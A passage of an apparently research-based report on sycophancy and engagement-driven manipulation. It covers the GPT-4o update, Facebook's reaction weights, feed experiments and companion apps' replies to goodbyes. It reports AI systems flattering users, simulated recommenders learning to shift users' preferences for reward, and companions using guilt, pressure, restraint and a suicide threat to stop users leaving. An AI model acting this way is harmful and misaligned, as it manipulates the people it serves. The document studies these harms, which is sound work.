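| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate. Chatbot Arena was the large exception, because people there rewarded agreement most when someone made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. These voters were choosing for themselves, so they resemble a companion's users more than paid annotators do.

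Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with automated judges. Judging instructions that emphasised values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, produced only about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played these values down. So training on a signal that favours agreement does not always produce the extreme behaviour observed by Williams and colleagues, whose simulated users rewarded harmful replies much more strongly than these judges did.

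### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday, April 28, it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

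OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

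An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is the main score plus w times the thumbs score, the honest reply has the higher total as long as w is below 0.5. At w = 0.4 the totals are 1.00 and 0.96, but at w = 0.6 they are 1.10 and 1.14, and training favours flattery. A small increase in the weight can reverse the result, even though the thumbs score is still only part of the total. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

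The additional reward signal was new in this update, but OpenAI says in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help shape its models' behaviour. The statement also says that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update is easy to misread as OpenAI's first use of these ratings in training. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's account, was surprised that the company seemed not to have used this data in this way before.

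### What the tests and testers found before launch

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version of ChatGPT generally looked good. The company also A/B tested it with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These users were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

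Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not test for sycophancy and did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

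In either case, the A/B test could not have served as an independent check, because it measured whether users liked the model after OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked. A version that had become better at winning approval without becoming more helpful would have passed easily.

Returning to the earlier version did not fully remove the sycophancy. OpenAI described that version's replies as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it, too, was sycophantic when released in late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. An auditor who compared only the withdrawn and restored versions would have missed the change made by the earlier update.

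Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The withdrawn version was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain crises that developed over weeks. People disagree about how much any version contributed to the crises.

### Memory and the changes OpenAI promised

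OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no data on this. It had also changed memory and user feedback in the same update, so the incident cannot show how much each contributed. The tests of stored profiles provide much better evidence about memory.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes to how it approves updates:

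- Problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty can block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- The checks before launch include tests for sycophancy.
- Testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates may go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

The company also said that it had been slow to recognise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

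### User feedback after the rollback

In December 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) described how OpenAI had used feedback before and after the incident. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces this Wall Street Journal article.

The article reports that user preferences had influenced GPT-4o well before April. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. Staff called training on these choices LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way scored little better on science or reasoning tests, but people loved them, and daily use rose sharply. Some employees warned that relying too much on the signal could make the model unsafe.

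After the rollback, OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less agreeable, and many users complained that it was cold. One wrote that the upgrade had "killed off" a friend and companion. These users asked for the return of GPT-4o, which user approval had helped to shape, and Altman brought it back for paying subscribers.

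The commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. In December, as Google gained ground, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He also wanted it at the top of LM Arena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. According to the Journal, Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

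The same memo called for more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and stored facts about the user. A model trained on users' approval would then also have access to notes about each user. In the simulations, a model trained under these conditions learned to single out the 2% of users who would reward harmful replies.

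## Facebook's weighting of emotional reactions

Thumbs ratings record only approval or disapproval. In 2016, Facebook began collecting more detail by letting users respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as a like. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation of leaked internal documents, reports that from 2017 the company counted each of the new reactions as five likes when ranking posts.

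Facebook's engineers chose this reward explicitly and gave it a numerical weight, so they could later change the weight and see what happened. In a companion agent with memory, a similar reward may arise without anyone planning it.

### How the ranking worked

Each time a user refreshed the feed, Facebook gave every candidate post a single score and sorted the posts by it. The score combined many factors, including predictions of how likely the post was to get a like, a reaction or a comment. Each kind of response had its own weight.

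A simplified version with invented numbers uses only likes and emoji reactions, where w is the weight of a reaction:

score = chance of a like + w × chance of an emoji reaction

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of giving it an emoji reaction. The same user has an 8% chance of liking a post about a political scandal and a 6% chance of giving it an angry emoji reaction.

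| Weight of a reaction | Score of the photo | Score of the political post | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 | Photo |
| 1.5 | 0.215 | 0.17 | Photo |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.32 | Political post |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | Political post |

The political post comes first only when the weight is above 2.4, even though the user is more likely to respond to the photo. If angry reactions have a weight of zero, the political post scores only 0.08.

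The formula does not account for what the user meant by the reaction. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once told a user to use the angry face to show dislike. Anyone who followed this advice would have seen more posts like the ones they disliked.

### Why a reaction counted as five likes

In 2017 Facebook was trying to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other on the site. Choosing an emoji required one more step than tapping "like", so the company treated it as a sign that the post had made a stronger emotional impression. Posts with many reactions also tended to keep users engaged. Facebook often gave high weights to new features that it wanted people to adopt. In public, it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

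One Facebook employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces, an employee asked whether the weights would lead to "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content".

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on toxic posts, low-quality political news and misinformation, including false claims about vaccines. This correlation does not show how much the weight on angry reactions had helped spread such posts, but a formula that rewards those reactions will tend to move them up the feed.

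The company took until September 2020 to remove the reward for anger:

| Date | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Cut every emoji reaction from five likes to four |
| April 2019 | Introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate amount of anger |
| Late 2019 | Considered giving different reactions different weights, but decided against it |
| 2020 | Cut every emoji reaction to one and a half likes |
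| September 2020 | Cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" to two likes |

The delay came partly from reluctance to rank emotions. Employees pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may need it. By 2020, further research had shown that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their posts.

Demotion also worked badly on the posts that had spread furthest. An average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no cap, and a few posts reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

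After Facebook cut the weight of anger to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these results. Facebook also adjusted other signals in the same overhaul, and stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes. The results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change to anger.

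### The criticism that anger was singled out

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline and graphic suggested Facebook had set out to reward anger, when "love" and the other new reactions had the same weight. The Post article mentions the equal weights near the start but then concentrates on anger. Techdirt's version wrongly describes the 2018 cut as applying only to anger; Merrill and Oremus report that all the reactions kept equal weights.

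The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on the rankings. The leaked figures support this. In a typical week, users gave 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five likes each, the angry reactions would equal about 2 billion likes and the loves 55 billion. The rarity of angry reactions may also help explain why removing them from the rankings had no visible effect on activity.

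The critics are right about Facebook's intentions and about the total influence of each emotion. But a reaction that is rare overall can still determine how high the posts that attract it rank, as anger does in the example above. The formula could reward anger without anyone at Facebook preferring it, because it treated every strong feeling as an equally good sign. ZifaMem's rule for saving emotional peaks does much the same.

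### What Twitter's ranking selected

Outsiders cannot repeat the analyses in Facebook's internal documents. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter from the outside in February 2023. For each of 806 US users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

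The users then read both sets in random order. They rated the emotions in each tweet and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see more like it. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings of the recent tweets usually varied:

| What users rated | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
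| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, since platforms keep the rankings that bring people back. Readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but not the political ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that this kind of ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

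Asking people what they want also has drawbacks. The researchers took each user's roughly 20 tweets and picked the ten the user had rated as most wanted. These were less angry and hostile, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side and fewer attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A companion that replaced emotional reactions with direct questions could likewise end up agreeing with its user more.

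The audit compared two feeds at one moment, so it could not show a person's reactions changing what they saw later. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined that link more closely on X (formerly Twitter) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, then compared posts from accounts the users followed with posts in the algorithmic feed. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them.

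The researchers attribute this to replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But the algorithm gives them much more weight than likes, and people often reply to object, so a few objections can outweigh many likes. The researchers add in Fast Company Middle East that the mismatch was stronger for Democrats, who objected more to the posts they replied to. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to reply or stay silent, so this explanation is based on patterns in ordinary use.

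### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence about what a feed does to its users. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. After three days without changes, some participants saw fewer posts expressing undemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party for a week, and others saw more. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

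Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100 while scrolling. Anger fell by 5 points when they saw fewer hostile posts and rose by 5 when they saw more, and sadness moved in the same directions by about 4 points. These effects did not appear in a survey after the experiment. Neither reducing nor increasing hostile posts significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked or shared posts. Facebook likewise removed the reward for anger without losing activity.

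Results were more mixed over a longer period. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for six months. The rankings promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. On average, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Even though the gap between parties narrowed, participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and their well-being did not measurably change.

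*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with the clearest lesson for companions. It randomly assigned 4,965 users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and moved their political views in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching users the other way had no comparable effect.

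Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly by the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was turned off. Something similar could happen with a companion. Deleting its memory resets the agent, but the user keeps the habits and expectations they formed while using it. Seeing no change in users after the deletion therefore does not prove that the memory never affected them.

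### Simulated recommenders that change what users want

In these experiments, researchers changed the feed and measured the effect on users. They did not test whether a recommender can learn to make users easier to please. Two teams have shown in simulation that it can.

Recommendations change a user's interests, which in turn change what the user clicks on. Because clicks are the recommender's reward, a system that learns to maximize long-term reward can get more of it by first changing the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*.

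They created five simulated users with different chances of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts. The "strong left" user, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Following research on polarisation, they assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side would make partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user and learned by trial and error which choices brought the most clicks in total.

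With the partisan users, it learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter identifying the user's side, the second quarter showing mostly posts from the opposing side, and the remaining half showing posts from the user's own side. It did not try to polarise the centrist, because the simulation made that impossible.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. Thirty left-wing posts would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong left user. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the later click rate to 75%, those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the other 22 posts would get 16.5, for a total of about 17. In the actual simulation, a simpler strategy of trying sources at random and then sticking with the most successful one got a similar total. Yet the learning process settled on polarisation each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training.

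Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to detect and discourage such changes. They described a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and a post as another list, x_t. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results gives the user's engagement with the post:

engagement = u_t · x_t

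The same post can then have a different value for the person the user was at the start, or for the person they would have become with random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. The table shows the total value of the posts that simulated users chose under three recommenders:

| Recommender's aim | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
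|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three measures, long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement looks best when judged only by users' current preferences, but its posts were worth almost nothing by the preferences users started with. Training on all three measures reduced engagement somewhat and kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been. This training also helped when the recommender had to learn from a model of users estimated from past choices.

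Both teams designed their simulated users so that changing the users' preferences would increase the recommender's reward, and Carroll and colleagues note that real settings may not have this property. The results show that a recommender can learn this behaviour, but not how often real ones do. They also don't show that a user's original preferences should always be the standard, because people change for good reasons. An auditor of a companion agent could still check whether this month's replies suit both the user's current preferences and those they had when they signed up a year ago.

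### From selecting posts to writing replies

A recommender chooses among existing posts, so it depends on people to write the provocative ones. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe a 2018 email to Facebook in which Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained that the most divisive posts were going viral and that this gave publishers a reason to make more. One BuzzFeed list about white people got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them critical, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. A companion writes its own replies, so if sounding alarmed gets a strong reaction, it can write another alarmed reply the next day, using what it remembers about that user.

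Someone furious about a Facebook post is usually angry with its author or subject and can keep using the site, but someone furious with a companion may stop talking to it. A companion that repeats whatever gets a strong reaction may therefore be more likely to produce worry, tenderness or dramatic reconciliations than outrage. This is a guess, since none of the research on feeds tested a relationship with the system itself.

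A companion with fixed weights also does not learn to plan as the simulated recommenders did, because no training process rewards it for changing the user now to get better reactions later. A provider that trained the model on long-term engagement would add that incentive.

Facebook's scale made its problem easier to find. The company could compare millions of posts that drew anger with separate judgements of their quality, then change one number for everyone. A single companion produces only one person's reactions, in private, and a bad month in the user's life can look much like a change in the agent. Pooling data from many companions would reveal habits they share, but if one has become alarmist and another flirtatious, the average may look normal. A companion may also be harder to correct. A provider could switch off a rule like ZifaMem's, but a model that picks up the user's feelings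 directly from the transcript has no separate weight for anger that could be set to zero.

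## Companion apps that act when users try to leave

A user who says goodbye has said they want to leave. If a reply gets them to write three more messages, a system that measures only reactions will count that reply as a success. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited how six popular companion apps reply to a goodbye, then tested the same kinds of reply on people. Five of the apps sometimes used guilt, curiosity or pressure to delay the user. These replies kept people talking, but apparently not because people enjoyed them.

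### What the apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a well-being app. Longer conversations contained a goodbye more often, in some cases more than half the time. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because a long conversation has more chances to include one of these expressions.

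For the audit, they collected 200 replies from each of six apps. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the users. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and the researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the answer. They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that the app could not draw on earlier ones. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics:

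| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
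| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Implies that the user needs permission to leave | "No, you're not going", with a role-played grab of the arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Continues as if the user had not said it | Returning to the previous topic | 3% |

The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have counted under more than one tactic.

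PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish never did. The often-quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

The average also combines very different tactics. The most common was the mildest, a remark like "You're leaving already?" that a friend might well make. The restraint tactic appeared in about 50 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps that used any of the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues had expected Flourish to behave differently because it focuses on mental health and operates as a public benefit corporation. But one app is not enough to tell which of its many differences from the others mattered.

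### How long people stayed, and what it cost the company

The paper reports three experiments, although the number in its abstract is four, which apparently includes the audit. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then sent a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. The experiment left out one rare tactic, ignoring the goodbye. People could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

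To estimate the harm to a company, the researchers showed a different group of 1,137 people one short exchange from an invented app. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The table combines the two experiments. Asterisks mark ratings that did not differ significantly from those for the neutral reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others |
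|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43* | 36* |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48* | 39* |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics increased the number of messages and words users sent and the time they spent in the chat. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that engagement rose up to 14-fold. The multiple is large because people who got the neutral reply sent almost nothing. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds.

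Jessie's line, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people longest and made them no more likely to want to quit. Emotional neglect had the smallest effect on engagement and one of the largest on the wish to leave the app for good. People also rated a company as more deserving of a lawsuit if it used restraint (37) or emotional neglect (31) than if it gave the neutral reply (17). Participants reported these intentions after reading a single exchange, and a user who has spent a year with a companion might be more forgiving or more hurt.

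In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), a podcast report, De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting manipulation by fear of missing out. When researchers in the experiment asked, though, people rated the fear-of-missing-out reply as significantly more manipulative than the neutral one and still didn't hold it against the app.

### Anger, curiosity and politeness

After the chat with Jessie, people rated how much anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they had felt when they read the reply to their goodbye. The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether a tactic increased a feeling and whether people who felt it more also stayed longer.

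Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time. This is consistent with users protesting briefly. Curiosity explained all three increases when Jessie hinted at something more to say. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of them.

A mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because nobody randomly assigned people to feel angry or curious. People also gave their ratings after any extra conversation, which could have changed how they remembered the moment.

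The transcripts suggest that people also kept replying out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written at least once more after one of the tactics. About 43% of these people replied politely, 31% showed curiosity and 15% reacted negatively, while 75% repeated that they were leaving. One person reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." The questionnaire had no items on politeness, so the researchers could not compare it with anger.

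The next experiment tested the fear-of-missing-out reply again on 1,160 people, after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. Conversation length did not affect how long people stayed. Curiosity averaged 68 out of 100 after this reply in both groups, compared with 50 and 52 after a neutral one. Enjoyment was between 56 and 58 in every group.

A monitor that flags unusually happy users would have found nothing here, because the people who stayed enjoyed themselves no more than those who left. A monitor that flags complaints would catch more cases of restraint, which drew negative reactions from a third of those who wrote back, but it would miss most cases of fear of missing out, where only 4% reacted badly. Comparing what users said they wanted with what they did next would catch both tactics.

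Users' anger could also affect a companion with memory, since a rule like ZifaMem's might store the quarrel over the goodbye. Nobody has tested whether the model would then repeat what it did when the user tried to leave.

The finding that guilt had no effect may not hold for long relationships either. People who spent 15 minutes with Jessie had little reason to feel responsible for her. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that the tactics trigger the human urge to care for someone in distress, and predicts that they will work better on more attached users. The experiment on conversation length doesn't refute this, because it compared 5 minutes with 15 and used a reply that appeals to curiosity.

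### Company replies and later studies

For *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*, WIRED asked the five companies for comment. A Replika spokesperson said the company designs its companion to let users log off easily and even encourages breaks. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not respond. Replika's answer describes the company's intent, so it could be true even though the audit found manipulative replies in 31% of Replika's conversations.

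In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues told the companions in five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app (*Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026). Most replied with sadness or asked for a reason. Nomi's companion wrote, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats. These were single messages and not a systematic test, as the researchers point out, but they show that similar replies still occurred after the first audit, and in apps it had not covered.

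For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman decided to delete her companion after her exams, when she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another companion sent its user notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking why she was with a person instead of with it. In the most serious case, a companion threatened suicide when the user tried to end the relationship. The user said this scared her and put her off trying another.

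Such a sample cannot show how common these events are, especially since the researchers recruited some people who had already posted about their experiences online. But it does show what happens when the user has a real relationship to lose, which neither Jessie nor the audit could. In a milder case, one user said she wanted to go out and talk to people, and her companion encouraged her, then reminded her that she would always have it.

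Karpas reports that most US bills on chatbot safety deal with transparency, for example by requiring regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Reminders would probably do little about these tactics, because the people in the experiments knew that Jessie was an AI companion and many still felt they should be polite to her.

### XiaoIce's target of longer conversations

Training a companion to have longer conversations could produce this behaviour even if nobody wrote instructions about goodbyes. Two companies have published how they turned conversation length into an objective.

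Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a companion with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) measured its success mainly by the expected number of conversation turns per session. They treated conversation as a series of decisions in which the user's responses provide the reward, and developed the system by trial and error to increase that number.

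XiaoIce's conversations rose from an average of 5 turns in the first version to 23 in the fourth, released in 2016, and stayed there through 2018. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the company's own study. XiaoIce also gained new skills, voice and more platforms during these years, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from the target.

One component of XiaoIce looked for signs that a user was losing interest, such as bland answers like "OK" and "I see", then proposed a new topic that the user was likely to enjoy. In a one-month test, it added half a turn to the average conversation. In a published example, a user writes "Ah! Boring" and soon says he is going to bed. XiaoIce tells him to go ahead, adds that it will see its idol in its dreams, and the conversation continues through a song recommendation to concert tickets. Whether or not an auditor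 would call this manipulation, the designers had planned for users losing interest.

Zhou and colleagues knew that developers could game their measure. A chatbot that keeps asking "what do you mean?" can lengthen the current conversation but drive people away later, so they averaged the measure over one to six months. This guards against replies that annoy people, but not against dependence, because someone who cannot stop talking to a companion will keep the average high for six months too. To address that risk, the designers ended each session after 30 minutes, which forced users to take a break. The longest typed conversation they recorded lasted more than 29 hours.

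By 2018, XiaoIce also retrieved 70% of its replies from its earlier conversations with users, after filtering them for empathy and fit with its persona. A reply from one conversation could therefore reach millions of other users. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether this reuse made particular habits more common over time.

### Chai's reward for getting another message

Chai's method made the user's next message the reward. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted to avoid paying people to rate replies, so they took labels from what users did. In the basic version, reply i in a conversation got the label

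y_i = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and 0 otherwise

They trained a small reward model to predict this label from the reply and the conversation before it. For each reply, the chatbot, a fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, wrote four candidates, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot's own weights did not change. But the reward model learned from everyone's conversations, so its scores affected all users, as Facebook's weights did, and this was not drift in the sense used here.

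The researchers also tried a second label, based on whether the user pressed the button for a different reply. They compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one, using new users over 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
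| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued conversation lengthened chats the most but did the least to bring people back, so conversation length was an imperfect proxy even for a company that cares only about keeping its users. In other tests, with more training data, a reward model for continued conversation made conversations about 50% longer. One that predicted the top star rating changed the length by only about 1%, within the margin of error. But users gave the top rating to 84% of the replies they rated, so the rating carried little information.

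Irvine and colleagues do not discuss goodbyes, but their label counts the last reply in a conversation as a failure whatever the value of K, and a courteous goodbye is usually the last reply. With K = 2, the setting that worked best, "Good night, sleep well" gets 0 if the user then leaves, while "Wait, there's something I never told you" gets 1 if the user writes back twice. An angry "I said I'm leaving" counts as much towards the label as a delighted question. Training a reward model on this label therefore encourages it to score clinging replies above courteous goodbyes.

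The audit doesn't clearly support this. Chai is the only audited company whose engagement training is documented in these sources, and its app had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that produced them. However, the system in the 2025 audit may have differed greatly from the one in the 2023 paper, and the other four companies may have trained for engagement without publishing it.

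### Where the behaviour came from

De Freitas and colleagues do not establish what causes the replies. They mention model optimisation, developer instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes, and say that designers may not know how common the behaviour is.

The model may also have learned this behavior from human writing. People in novels and films beg each other to stay, and Chai had fine-tuned its chatbot on literature because ordinary dialogue made it dull. On platforms where users create characters, the character's description can also cause the behavior. A user created the companion that threatened suicide and based it on a book character who had a mental illness.

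Drift in one user's stored memory can explain very little of what the audit found. Each conversation began fresh and contained only four exchanges before the goodbye, so there was almost no history for the companion to have adapted to. But the same words from a companion that someone has used for a year could have any of these causes, and reading them would not reveal which. Different evidence would be needed for each:

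| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The provider's instructions | The replies stop when staff remove a line from the prompt and keep the same model |
| A character's description | The replies follow the character into other people's accounts and stop when someone edits the description |
| Training or ranking for engagement | The replies become common only after that training, or the reward model scores them above a plain goodbye |
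| Imitation of human writing | The model already gave such replies before any training for engagement |
| Drift | The replies increase in an old account, are rare in a new one and stop when someone removes the memory |

Only a provider can collect most of this evidence, because it requires old versions of the model, the full prompt or the scores given to replies that users never saw. An outsider can compare old and new accounts, and can sometimes delete a memory. Both accounts have to be tested at the same time, since an update could change them overnight.

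The causes can also work together. A provider might tell a companion to show that it misses the user, and the memory might then supply whatever that user finds hardest to resist. Removing either the instruction or the memory would stop the replies, so showing that one is a cause would not rule out the other. Features outside the conversation are easier to trace because somebody must have built them. For example, Rauh and colleagues found that HiWaifu shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters when a user closes a chat.

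In a case from Chen and Hiniker's interviews, a man told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what had made it worry. If the system stored the exchange, his concern could have encouraged more such remarks. The model might also have said the same to a stranger. To find out whether stored information affected the reply, an outsider would need to know what the system had stored about him and what it would have replied without that information.

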